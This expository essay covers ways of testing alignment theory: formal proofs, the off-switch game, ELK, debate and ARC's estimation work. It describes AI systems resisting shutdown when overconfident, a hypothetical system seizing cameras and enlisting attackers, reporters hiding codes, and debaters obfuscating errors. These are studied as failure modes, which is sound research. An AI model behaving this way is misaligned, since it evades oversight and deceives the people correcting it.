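Better still, someone else can write the statement before there is a proof. One reader of Lorell's announcement had already formalised the conjecture independently and without AI. That reader connected Lorell's proof to their own statement with a little extra code, then used a stricter tool to confirm that the proof established exactly that statement and used only permitted axioms. After that, nobody had to trust anything an AI system had written. Two people could still have misunderstood the conjecture in the same way, but that is much less likely than one person overlooking an assumption added by a model.

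Another reader asked a team of AI models to look for tricks in the proof and compare the statement with the intended theorem, and the models approved it. This is weaker evidence because, as a commenter pointed out, models that read another model's text may fall into the same way of thinking, so their approval is not independent, even if nobody intended this.

Checking that a statement matches a paper is easier than checking that it matches the world. Software engineers faced this problem long before alignment theorists did. In 2009, Klein and colleagues reported a formal verification of seL4, the core of an operating system. The engineers had a working system to compare their formal specification with, yet according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), it took extensive revision to make the specification match the system's intended behavior.

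Lean proofs have begun to appear in alignment theory too. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem in Lean, presents it as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, and formally defines alignment as a relation between an agent's preferences and human values. But nobody in the dispute over coherence theorems doubted the theorem's proof. The theorem assumes complete preferences, and Thornley doubted that capable agents must have them. The Lean proof makes people surer that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show that capable agents must have complete preferences.

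Formalisation is more useful for a theorem like the one about resampling, which was new and had few expert readers, and which other work already relied on. It also forces the author to write every assumption into the theorem's statement, so readers can consider whether each one holds for real AI systems.

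## Testing ideas on toy models

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. A researcher can find out how much each assumption matters by building a toy model, changing one assumption at a time and working out the new answer. Toy models are useful for refuting general claims, because one small counterexample is enough. Gillen and Harwood's numerical search refuted the resampling theorem this way. A toy model can also expose an unstated assumption, and its result sometimes surprises the person who built it, but it can't show that the same thing happens in large systems.

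### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) tests the claim that any machine with a goal will resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, a robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether this action is good.

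Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who always judges correctly will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore serves its own goal best by leaving the switch alone, so the general claim is false.

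Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. This exceeds 2, the value of acting immediately, only if *e* is below 0.4, the probability that the action is bad. More generally, a robot that thinks an action is probably good will wait only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be by acting.

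The original paper assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped both assumptions and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error. The choice depends on only five statistics, so the basic result did not come from the particular forms chosen in the original paper.

### Changing one assumption at a time

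A more damaging criticism concerned the assumption that the robot's beliefs are roughly right. Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a system learning what people value has a reason to obey a shutdown command only if the command gives it information about which actions are good. A programmer's mistake can remove that reason.

Suppose the programmers wrongly give the robot a 0.99 probability that the action is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot then calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts without consulting the human. If the true probability is still 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5.

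By Bayes' rule, the wrong prior outweighs the information in the human's command. With the correct prior probability of 0.6, a robot that sees the human reach for the switch should conclude that the action has only a 7% chance of being good. With the wrong prior, it calculates an 84% chance that the action is good and the human has made a mistake.

To see which assumption is responsible, one can change them separately.

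| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

Neither change alone makes the robot bypass the human. Someone who tried only the wrong prior would have concluded that overconfidence is harmless, because waiting for a perfect human never makes the outcome worse. Researchers should therefore change one assumption at a time, to learn what caused any difference, and then change them in pairs.

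*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops another assumption, that the human can see everything the robot sees. The robot may then do best to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. The calculation above may explain why, since a person who reasons perfectly from incomplete information will still stop some good actions, so *e* can be above zero.

These refutations were useful to designers. Carey recommended looking for systems that accept shutdown under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works, instead of requiring the robot's entire prior and reward function to be right. But neither the game nor its variants show what a trained language model would do, since it may not weigh its options this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that they believed their core insight, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions,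 would generalise beyond the model. The game is not evidence for that belief, though it may be true.

### Programs that read each other's code

The main result of the off-switch game was probably predictable in advance, but it is much harder to predict what programs will do when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. When two of the FairBots described earlier play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. One might expect the reasoning to be circular, so that neither program finds a proof and both defect.

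*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short derivation of why they cooperate instead. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, as long as the system proves only true statements.

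Löb's theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence S equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P is true".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove "if S has a proof, then P is true". It can also prove that S has a proof, by checking the one it was given, so it can prove P.
2. For FairBot, a proof of P makes P true. So if S has a proof, P is true.
3. Step 2 is exactly what S asserts, so the argument up to this point is a proof of S.
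4. Since S has a proof, P is true.

The FairBot result appeared in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a paper from a MIRI workshop. The result assumed that programs could find proofs of any length. Andrew Critch changed that one assumption in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and showed that programs limited to proofs of a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

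A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect sounds more generous than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. Let P be the statement "this program defects against its copy". If P has a proof, the program finds it and defects, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and both copies defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that some designs that one would expect to defect cooperate instead, and vice versa. They also list ten open problems and conclude that researchers still understand even single games of this kind poorly.

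These outcomes follow from rules a few lines long and were not put into the model by hand. They show that a program with a friendlier default does not necessarily get friendlier results. But applying them to real institutions or AI systems requires the strong assumption that each player can fully see the other's true operating procedures, as in Critch and colleagues' model. Two neural networks could in principle inspect each other's weights, but nobody knows how to prove much about what a large network will do.

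### Estimating a network's output without running it

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a network's average output by reasoning from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate, and it is weaker than a proof. The usual method, sampling, is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare disasters. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the separate probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

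The average output of a simple artificial neuron can be calculated without sampling. Suppose the neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, and its inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06, and one over 10,000 inputs by about 0.006.

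ARC hypothesizes that, for every kind of network, a mechanistic method given a short explanation of the network's structure can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The first version had a loophole because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring a single explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network.

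ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the principle depends on the word, because without it sampling itself would trivially satisfy the principle. ARC's working rule is that a mechanistic method must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a structural argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method adjusts its estimate only for those 100 inputs, out of perhaps billions, so the estimate stays very close to 0 until someone finds a structural reason for the pattern. A method that beats sampling by a wide margin is easier to judge, because it is useful whether or not it is mechanistic.

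### What ARC's results show so far

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that competed with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported the main result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They ran tests on multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights and no training.

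Each neuron in a wide network adds up many inputs, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. The method describes this distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. Starting with the inputs, whose cumulants are known, the method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. If it tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network of width *n*, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ. With *K* = 3, doubling the width divides this error by eight.

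On networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get the right answers for comparison.

They also estimated the probability of rare outputs, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For outputs with a probability of 1 in 569,500, the method's relative error was under 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an output even once.

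*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also notes that ARC's methods often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the process was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC calls the result for random networks part of the "base case", as in a proof by induction, and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

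ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters, handles sequences of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC worked out this error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC only roughly matched sampling.

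The approach failed on a 432-parameter network that handles sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what several of its neurons do and used the idea to build a better network by hand, but they couldn't turn this partial understanding into a competitive estimate of the accuracy. They published the problem as a challenge. One reader found patterns that described the network's internal states well. A participant in the discussion then asked whether the reader could use these patterns to estimate the accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

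Size does not explain why ARC failed on the trained network. A random network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 197,000 weights, over 400 times as many. The effects of random weights nearly cancel out, leaving bell curves, while training creates specific structure that a method has to find. ARC's success on random networks is therefore weak evidence about the networks that worry alignment researchers, which are all trained.

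### What a score does for theory

ARC's work before 2025 had similar aims, but *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that this work had no particular benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough. Theorists can now run a proposed method and measure how far it falls short of sampling. Outsiders can do the same without accepting any of ARC's philosophy, which is one sign that a research programme isn't drifting.

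The score also led to better theory. ARC had described the general method of tracking cumulants in 2022, and without a score that version might have seemed finished. ARC says it discovered the adjustments that make the method accurate because it decided to compete with sampling. When Wu and colleagues removed two of these adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

A score measures only what someone chose to test, so ARC could keep improving its results on random networks for years without being able to explain a trained one. *AlgZoo* partly guards against this, because anyone can check whether ARC has solved the 432-parameter case.

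### Objections to ARC's agenda

The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from a researcher who had recently left ARC. He pointed out that some of a language model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. For example, it completes "Barack" with "Obama" because those words occur together in its training text. Anyone explaining the model has to take such facts as given. But if they may also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, their explanation is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well. He saw no workable way to separate the facts that can be taken as given from those that need explaining, and thought an automated search for explanations might use up its resources on irrelevant questions.

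ARC replied in 2026 that researchers should explain everything that is pure computation. For example, they should be able to predict from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen hurts its chances of winning. They would take facts from data only where necessary, and prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This makes the plan clearer and easier to refute, but nobody has yet tested it on a model trained on real data.

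Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC's answer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The essay says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that good toy examples would be a "huge win" and continued failure a "huge red flag".

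A mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC thought its attempt to combine logic and statistics in one formal language was confused, but publicly withdrew that part of his criticism after a conversation with Aaronson. He still expects the most ambitious version to fail because of cryptography or the limits of provability. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He calls the agenda a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

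### False confidence from small cases

Toy models can also make researchers too confident. Commenters on Wentworth's 2025 update about his research plan complained that he and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory of concepts. One compared this to a mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers, who went from particular cases to the most general principles, skipping the levels in between. This commenter thought the theory of natural latents lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree.

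Another commenter thought that Wentworth and Lorell had understood "some extremely toy cases a bit better" but were wrong to believe that a definitive theory was close. This commenter guessed that at least 10,000 other contributions had added as much to our understanding of concepts. The first commenter replied that this was far too many and praised Wentworth's philosophical work, but wasn't sure the mathematics was useful. The second then conceded that the number might be nearer 1,000.

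These numbers are guesses, but the complaint about method is fair. A gas at equilibrium and a repeatedly rolled die fit the definition of a natural latent almost perfectly, so anyone would choose examples like them to illustrate it.

Researchers can guard against this by choosing their next few cases before they know whether the idea works on them, and by letting a sceptic choose some. For natural latents, a sceptic might choose "tree", "promise" and "humour", and check which the definition fits. It also helps to make the cases steadily harder until the method fails, and to publish the failure, as ARC did with its 432-parameter network.

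## Searching for ways a proposal could fail

A theorist can also test a proposed training method without training anything, by imagining steadily harder cases until the method fails. Christiano turned this into a procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He most wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects an algorithm as uncompetitive if systems trained with it would be much costlier or less useful than ordinary ones.

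In outline, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Propose an algorithm, which can be vague at first.
2. Tell a story in which it fails, ideally one that defeats a whole class of similar algorithms. If no story comes to mind, specify the algorithm in more detail, because a concrete algorithm is easier to attack.
3. Add detail to the story until it either holds together or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
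4. If the story holds, repair or replace the algorithm. If it collapses, keep the algorithm and look for another story.

Christiano's search can end well in two ways. He might find a precise algorithm that nobody can tell a failure story about, and then it is time to build and test it. Or he might combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment is impossible in some simple case, which he would also count as a victory. If every algorithm looks doomed, he may adopt an explicit bridging assumption about the world that rules out some of the stories, which other people can then examine.

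### From human feedback to imitative generalization

Christiano's first worked example is a system trained on human feedback. It watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than its raters. Its search picks a plan in which it gains influence in ways people can't see, then uses that influence to take over the cameras and show a fiction that looks better than any real outcome.

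Christiano tests the story by making it more specific. The system might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. None of this contradicts anything he knows, so he rejects the algorithm, even though he is unsure whether or when this would happen.

The obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. In iterated amplification, developers train such assistants by breaking hard questions into pieces small enough for people to check. In Christiano's next story, the system has knowledge that nobody can break up this way. It trains on a huge amount of video and learns to predict events off screen too, such as what code a computer is running. Training found this knowledge through a search too long for the assistants to repeat, with too many intermediate results for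 them to memorise. Developers fall behind their competitors if they refuse to use the system's predictions, but if they use them, they again have no way to find out whether a plan will tamper with the cameras.

Imitative generalization is meant to close that gap. Developers search only among models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help, and choose the one that lets people predict the data best. People could then use the same model to work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

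Against this, Christiano imagined a system that predicts video by simulating atoms and reading the video data off the simulated computer that stores it. A model that lets people make the same predictions must contain all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about how atoms make up diamonds or burglars wouldn't improve the predictions, and it would make the model more complicated, which the search penalises. The search therefore leaves those facts out, and people end up with an excellent predictor that can't answer their questions.

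This story turned out to be inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano felt what he calls "a temporary sigh of relief", but he soon rebuilt the story. The system must reason roughly about some parts of the world, yet its rough concepts could still be more detailed than human ones, or alien to us. Again, nothing would lead the search to include a translation into human terms.

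Someone determined enough can rebuild almost any failure story, so it matters what the new version assumes. In this case, the new version is more plausible than the old one because it assumes less, requiring only unfamiliar concepts rather than a simulation of every atom. A story becomes more suspect when each repair adds another unlikely circumstance.

### Why aim at the worst case

An algorithm that has to work in every plausible situation is harder to find than one that usually works, but Christiano thinks the search for it may go faster. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use simple or extreme examples, because the algorithm is supposed to handle those too. They also don't need to forecast what future AI will look like.

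One commenter found this misleading, because meeting the standard means ruling out every plausible story. Christiano replied that researchers are still far from an algorithm that is hard to break, and can iterate quickly until then. So the speed comes from rejecting bad proposals, and he does not promise a quick way to confirm a good one.

Another commenter compared the method to a technique for writing software automatically. One program proposes a candidate, and a second searches for an input on which it fails. Each new candidate must handle every failing input found so far. The process stops when the second program establishes that no failing input exists. Christiano's method has no such stopping point, because nobody can search all plausible worlds. He expects at most some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a failure story.

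Christiano finds a precedent in early cryptography. Before cryptographers had good definitions, they told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. He admits that most of theoretical computer science gets past this stage quickly. A theorist can specify every link in a network that would be difficult for an algorithm to search, but a story about the world always leaves something out.

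Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic. Attackers do break systems that come with security proofs. Christiano thought that theorists could usually have described those attacks beforehand, and that designers had not made security a priority. He suggested checking this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, by comparing its theoretical model with a real implementation. He also said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had been subtly wrong. Cryptography shows that storytelling can lead to good definitions, but cryptographers could prove things only after they had those definitions, and alignment researchers are still at the storytelling stage.

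Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. He attributed his optimism largely to a mixture of intuitions. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and that only empirical work matters. He therefore wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel, and expected experiments and engineering to cost far more than theory in the end, even if the theory succeeded.

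### When a story is strong enough

Rohin Shah liked the method but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was strong enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Years earlier, people had raised a similar objection to iterated amplification, asking how it could translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one of them. Shah wanted to know what had changed since.

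Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, "so I have a pretty low bar". He added that iterated amplification had probably always had failure stories, but as late as mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By his account, then, the stories met his bar well before he set the algorithm aside. He says his views stopped changing so quickly in large part because he had moved towards applied work in 2016. He also points out that there is no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it, which makes the rule less strict in practice than it sounds.

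Shah's deeper worry was that one failure story applies to every algorithm. Nobody can fully control what a system learns, so it might do harm in some unforeseen situation. If that story is enough to reject an algorithm, the method rejects all of them. Christiano considers it only the start of a story. He would next ask what kind of model the training produced, and why that model does well in training but harms people in the new situation. Then he would try to refute the story by finding another model that training would favour over the harmful one.

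He agreed that deciding when to stop adding detail takes discretion, and Shah still doubted being able to reproduce his judgements. This is a real weakness, because a standard that only its inventor can apply is close to the private framework that critics complain about. Writing out the learned model, why training favours it and what harm it does would at least let someone else test the failure story as hard as its author tested the algorithm.

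### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

ARC opened this game to outsiders in the winter of 2021–22. The problem came from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault with many sensors and mechanical devices. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the predictor must in some sense know this to forecast the video correctly. The aim is to train another part, the reporter, to answer honestly when people ask whether the diamond is still there.

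People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two different reporters do equally well on those. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They disagree only when a plan fools the person, which is when honesty matters. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

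Christiano and colleagues describe the research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it produces a bad reporter. The breaker has to argue that the system understands the question and knows the right answer, but gives an unambiguously wrong one. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label what really happened. Suppose a person could find 100 security flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 doesn't notice. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all 100 flaws. It passes every test the operator can set, but still misses an attack based on physics that no person understands.

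Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that handled every counterexample published so far. An entrant could win without solving the problem, by forcing the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. In the first round, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people sent in 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals by the end. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000. No entry earned the $50,000 reserved for the most promising new ideas.

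The table gives some of the main types of proposal and the case ARC used against each.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state like a roll of the dice, to pick one of the situations that fit the video |
| Reward a reporter whose answers help another AI system work out what the predictor knows | The reporter hides a code in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon |
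| Penalise a reporter that another system could easily adapt to predict human beliefs | The reporter simulates the human in a scrambled form that is too hard to adapt |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | A tiny change, like inserting the word "not", can mean a big change in the world, so honest answers jump too |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | One predictor adds a new way of predicting, and simulating a human is easier than translating it |

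Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person can be much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. If so, rewarding good behaviour tends to favour a simulator that has learned to imitate that behaviour. The Alignment Research Center suspected before the contest that better training data would not be enough and that a solution would require looking at the reporter's internal structure, and the entries gave it little reason to change its mind.

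The organisers had also underestimated how similar the entries would be. A handful of families covered about 90% of them, and most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. This could mean that there are few natural approaches and people had now tried most of them, but it is much weaker evidence for that than the same agreement among 197 people who had never seen ARC's report. The entrants had all read the report, which explained the problem in ARC's terms and suggested where to look.

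ARC posed the problem, looked for counterexamples to proposals, and judged the results. It admitted to making fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was also unsure whether one of its own counterexamples, against proposals to compress the predictor's state, was computationally feasible. The requirements also grew stricter over time. By the time of the contest, a proposal had to work in a world with all nine of the awkward features that earlier counterexamples had relied on, or show that some of them could not occur together. The features may be plausible individually but not in combination, which was the problem with the story about simulating atoms.

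In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. Nobody had solved it by then, and ARC later concentrated on estimating what networks will do from their weights. But the contest produced a public list of proposals and their counterexamples, so the next person with one of these ideas can find out in an hour why it may not work.

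### Debate and the flaw in its argument

Debate has been through a longer test. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose an AI system claims that a computation of about a million steps, too many for a person to check, ends in "yes". In a debate, the system states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They then do the same with that half, and so on. Because 2²⁰ is about a million, only one step remains after 20 rounds, and a person can check it.

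The general result covers all problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. A person who can only check a short proof is limited to the class NP, which is almost certainly much smaller. But the result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls too strong an assumption because it gives them unlimited computing power. A real opponent may not be able to find the half with the mistake, as an opponent with unlimited power always can.

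*Debate update* (2020), by Beth Barnes and Christiano, describes tests with human judges and debaters that revealed the weakness in debate. Some of the problems they found could be fixed. Cross-examination, for example, helped to prevent a dishonest debater from using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning after hearing the reply. But they had no fix for what they named obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate, so the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the error.

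For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The debater splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one assertion is false. But neither can tell which, because no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If one assertion in ten is false in each round, an opponent who guesses will follow the error through six rounds only once in a million debates.

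This example needs no human participants. Anyone could have written it down in 2018, since factoring is the standard hard problem of cryptography. Christiano later wrote in a comment on *My research methodology* that the issues Barnes reported should have been obvious in advance, but that too many things might have been broken for him to give each the attention it deserved.

Researchers could in principle have found the problem by reasoning alone, but the trials showed them which of many possible problems to take seriously. The mathematical model excluded the difficulty by assumption, so someone working within it had no particular reason to ask what a debater does when the error can't be found. The human debaters ran into the difficulty because they had limited time and wanted to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscation emerged naturally in the experiments, which suggests that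 it may be the usual outcome in some settings.

Researchers can test other conceptual proposals this way. The AI systems that debate was designed for did not exist in 2020, but people could play their parts. Whenever a proposal gives roles to several parties, researchers can recruit people to fill them and pay them for winning. A failure is informative because a trick that occurs to a person will probably occur to a more capable system. A success is much weaker evidence, since a more capable system might find tricks that none of the participants thought of.

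### The prover-estimator protocol

The first repair, in 2024, dropped the repeated splitting. An honest debater with limited computing power could then win, but the debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which removed much of the reason to use debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues restored the splitting of arguments into subclaims and changed the opponent's task. One system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a person supplies the answer. The prover gains only if it bet in the right direction, and the gain is proportional to the estimator's error.

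Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is about 0.01. A prover who doesn't know where its own mistake is can't gain much by betting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a reviewer of a tangled program who can't point to a bug but can say there is probably one somewhere and ask for tests.

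The theorem shows that an honest prover can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Lying lowers the payoff, because for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but only by a limited factor.

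The guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover have the correct answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and that its argument be stable. Stability with parameter ρ means that if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. In the worst case, a 25% chance of a flaw in each study guarantees that the majority changes, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps fails if any one step fails. A 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

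By the same calculation, the protocol helps little with the debate about a million-step computation. Each claim there depends on two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2. With 20 rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/2²¹, or about one in two million, and developers would need around a million debates, as many as the computation has steps, to get a useful training signal. The estimator's computation is another limit, because it grows by a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. It is hard to keep both ρ and *q* low, since arguments that can absorb errors tend to rest on many pieces of evidence.

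The protocol rejects honest arguments that are unstable. This is the safe mistake, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that dishonest provers still lose when stability fails. But when arguments are unstable, the protocol still can't tell long, delicate honest ones from dishonest ones that only look like them, which was the difficulty in 2020.

According to the July 2026 version of the paper, the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it should have limited the overall probability of error in each subclaim. Three researchers found the mistake, fixed it and joined the paper as authors.

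Even the corrected theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. Its proof constructs one with an algorithm that nobody can run, since each step requires the true answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents on games of this type and found that the agents settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others stopped conveying information. Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives at equilibrium don't reliably lead to the right behaviour after training.

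The first version of the paper also relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable, though it acknowledged that the protocol could not verify independence. A self-described outsider examined this problem in *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*. If three reports are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three copied the same source, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and a judge who sees only that the reports agree can't tell whether they are independent.

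### What survival proves

The same problem affects critics. Suppose someone's initial estimate is that a proposal has a 10% chance of being sound. Five critics examine it independently. Each would find the flaw in an unsound proposal 30% of the time, and none would reject a sound one. These numbers are purely illustrative. An unsound proposal gets past all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the proposal survives, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is sound:

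0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.17) ≈ 0.40

Five failed attacks have quadrupled the estimate, but the proposal is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five critics share a blind spot that hides the flaw. An unsound proposal then survives with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17, or about 0.58, and the probability that a surviving proposal is sound rises only to about 16%. The table shows the effect of adding more critics of the same kind.

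| Critics who find no flaw | Probability of soundness if critics are independent | If there is a 50% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 16% |
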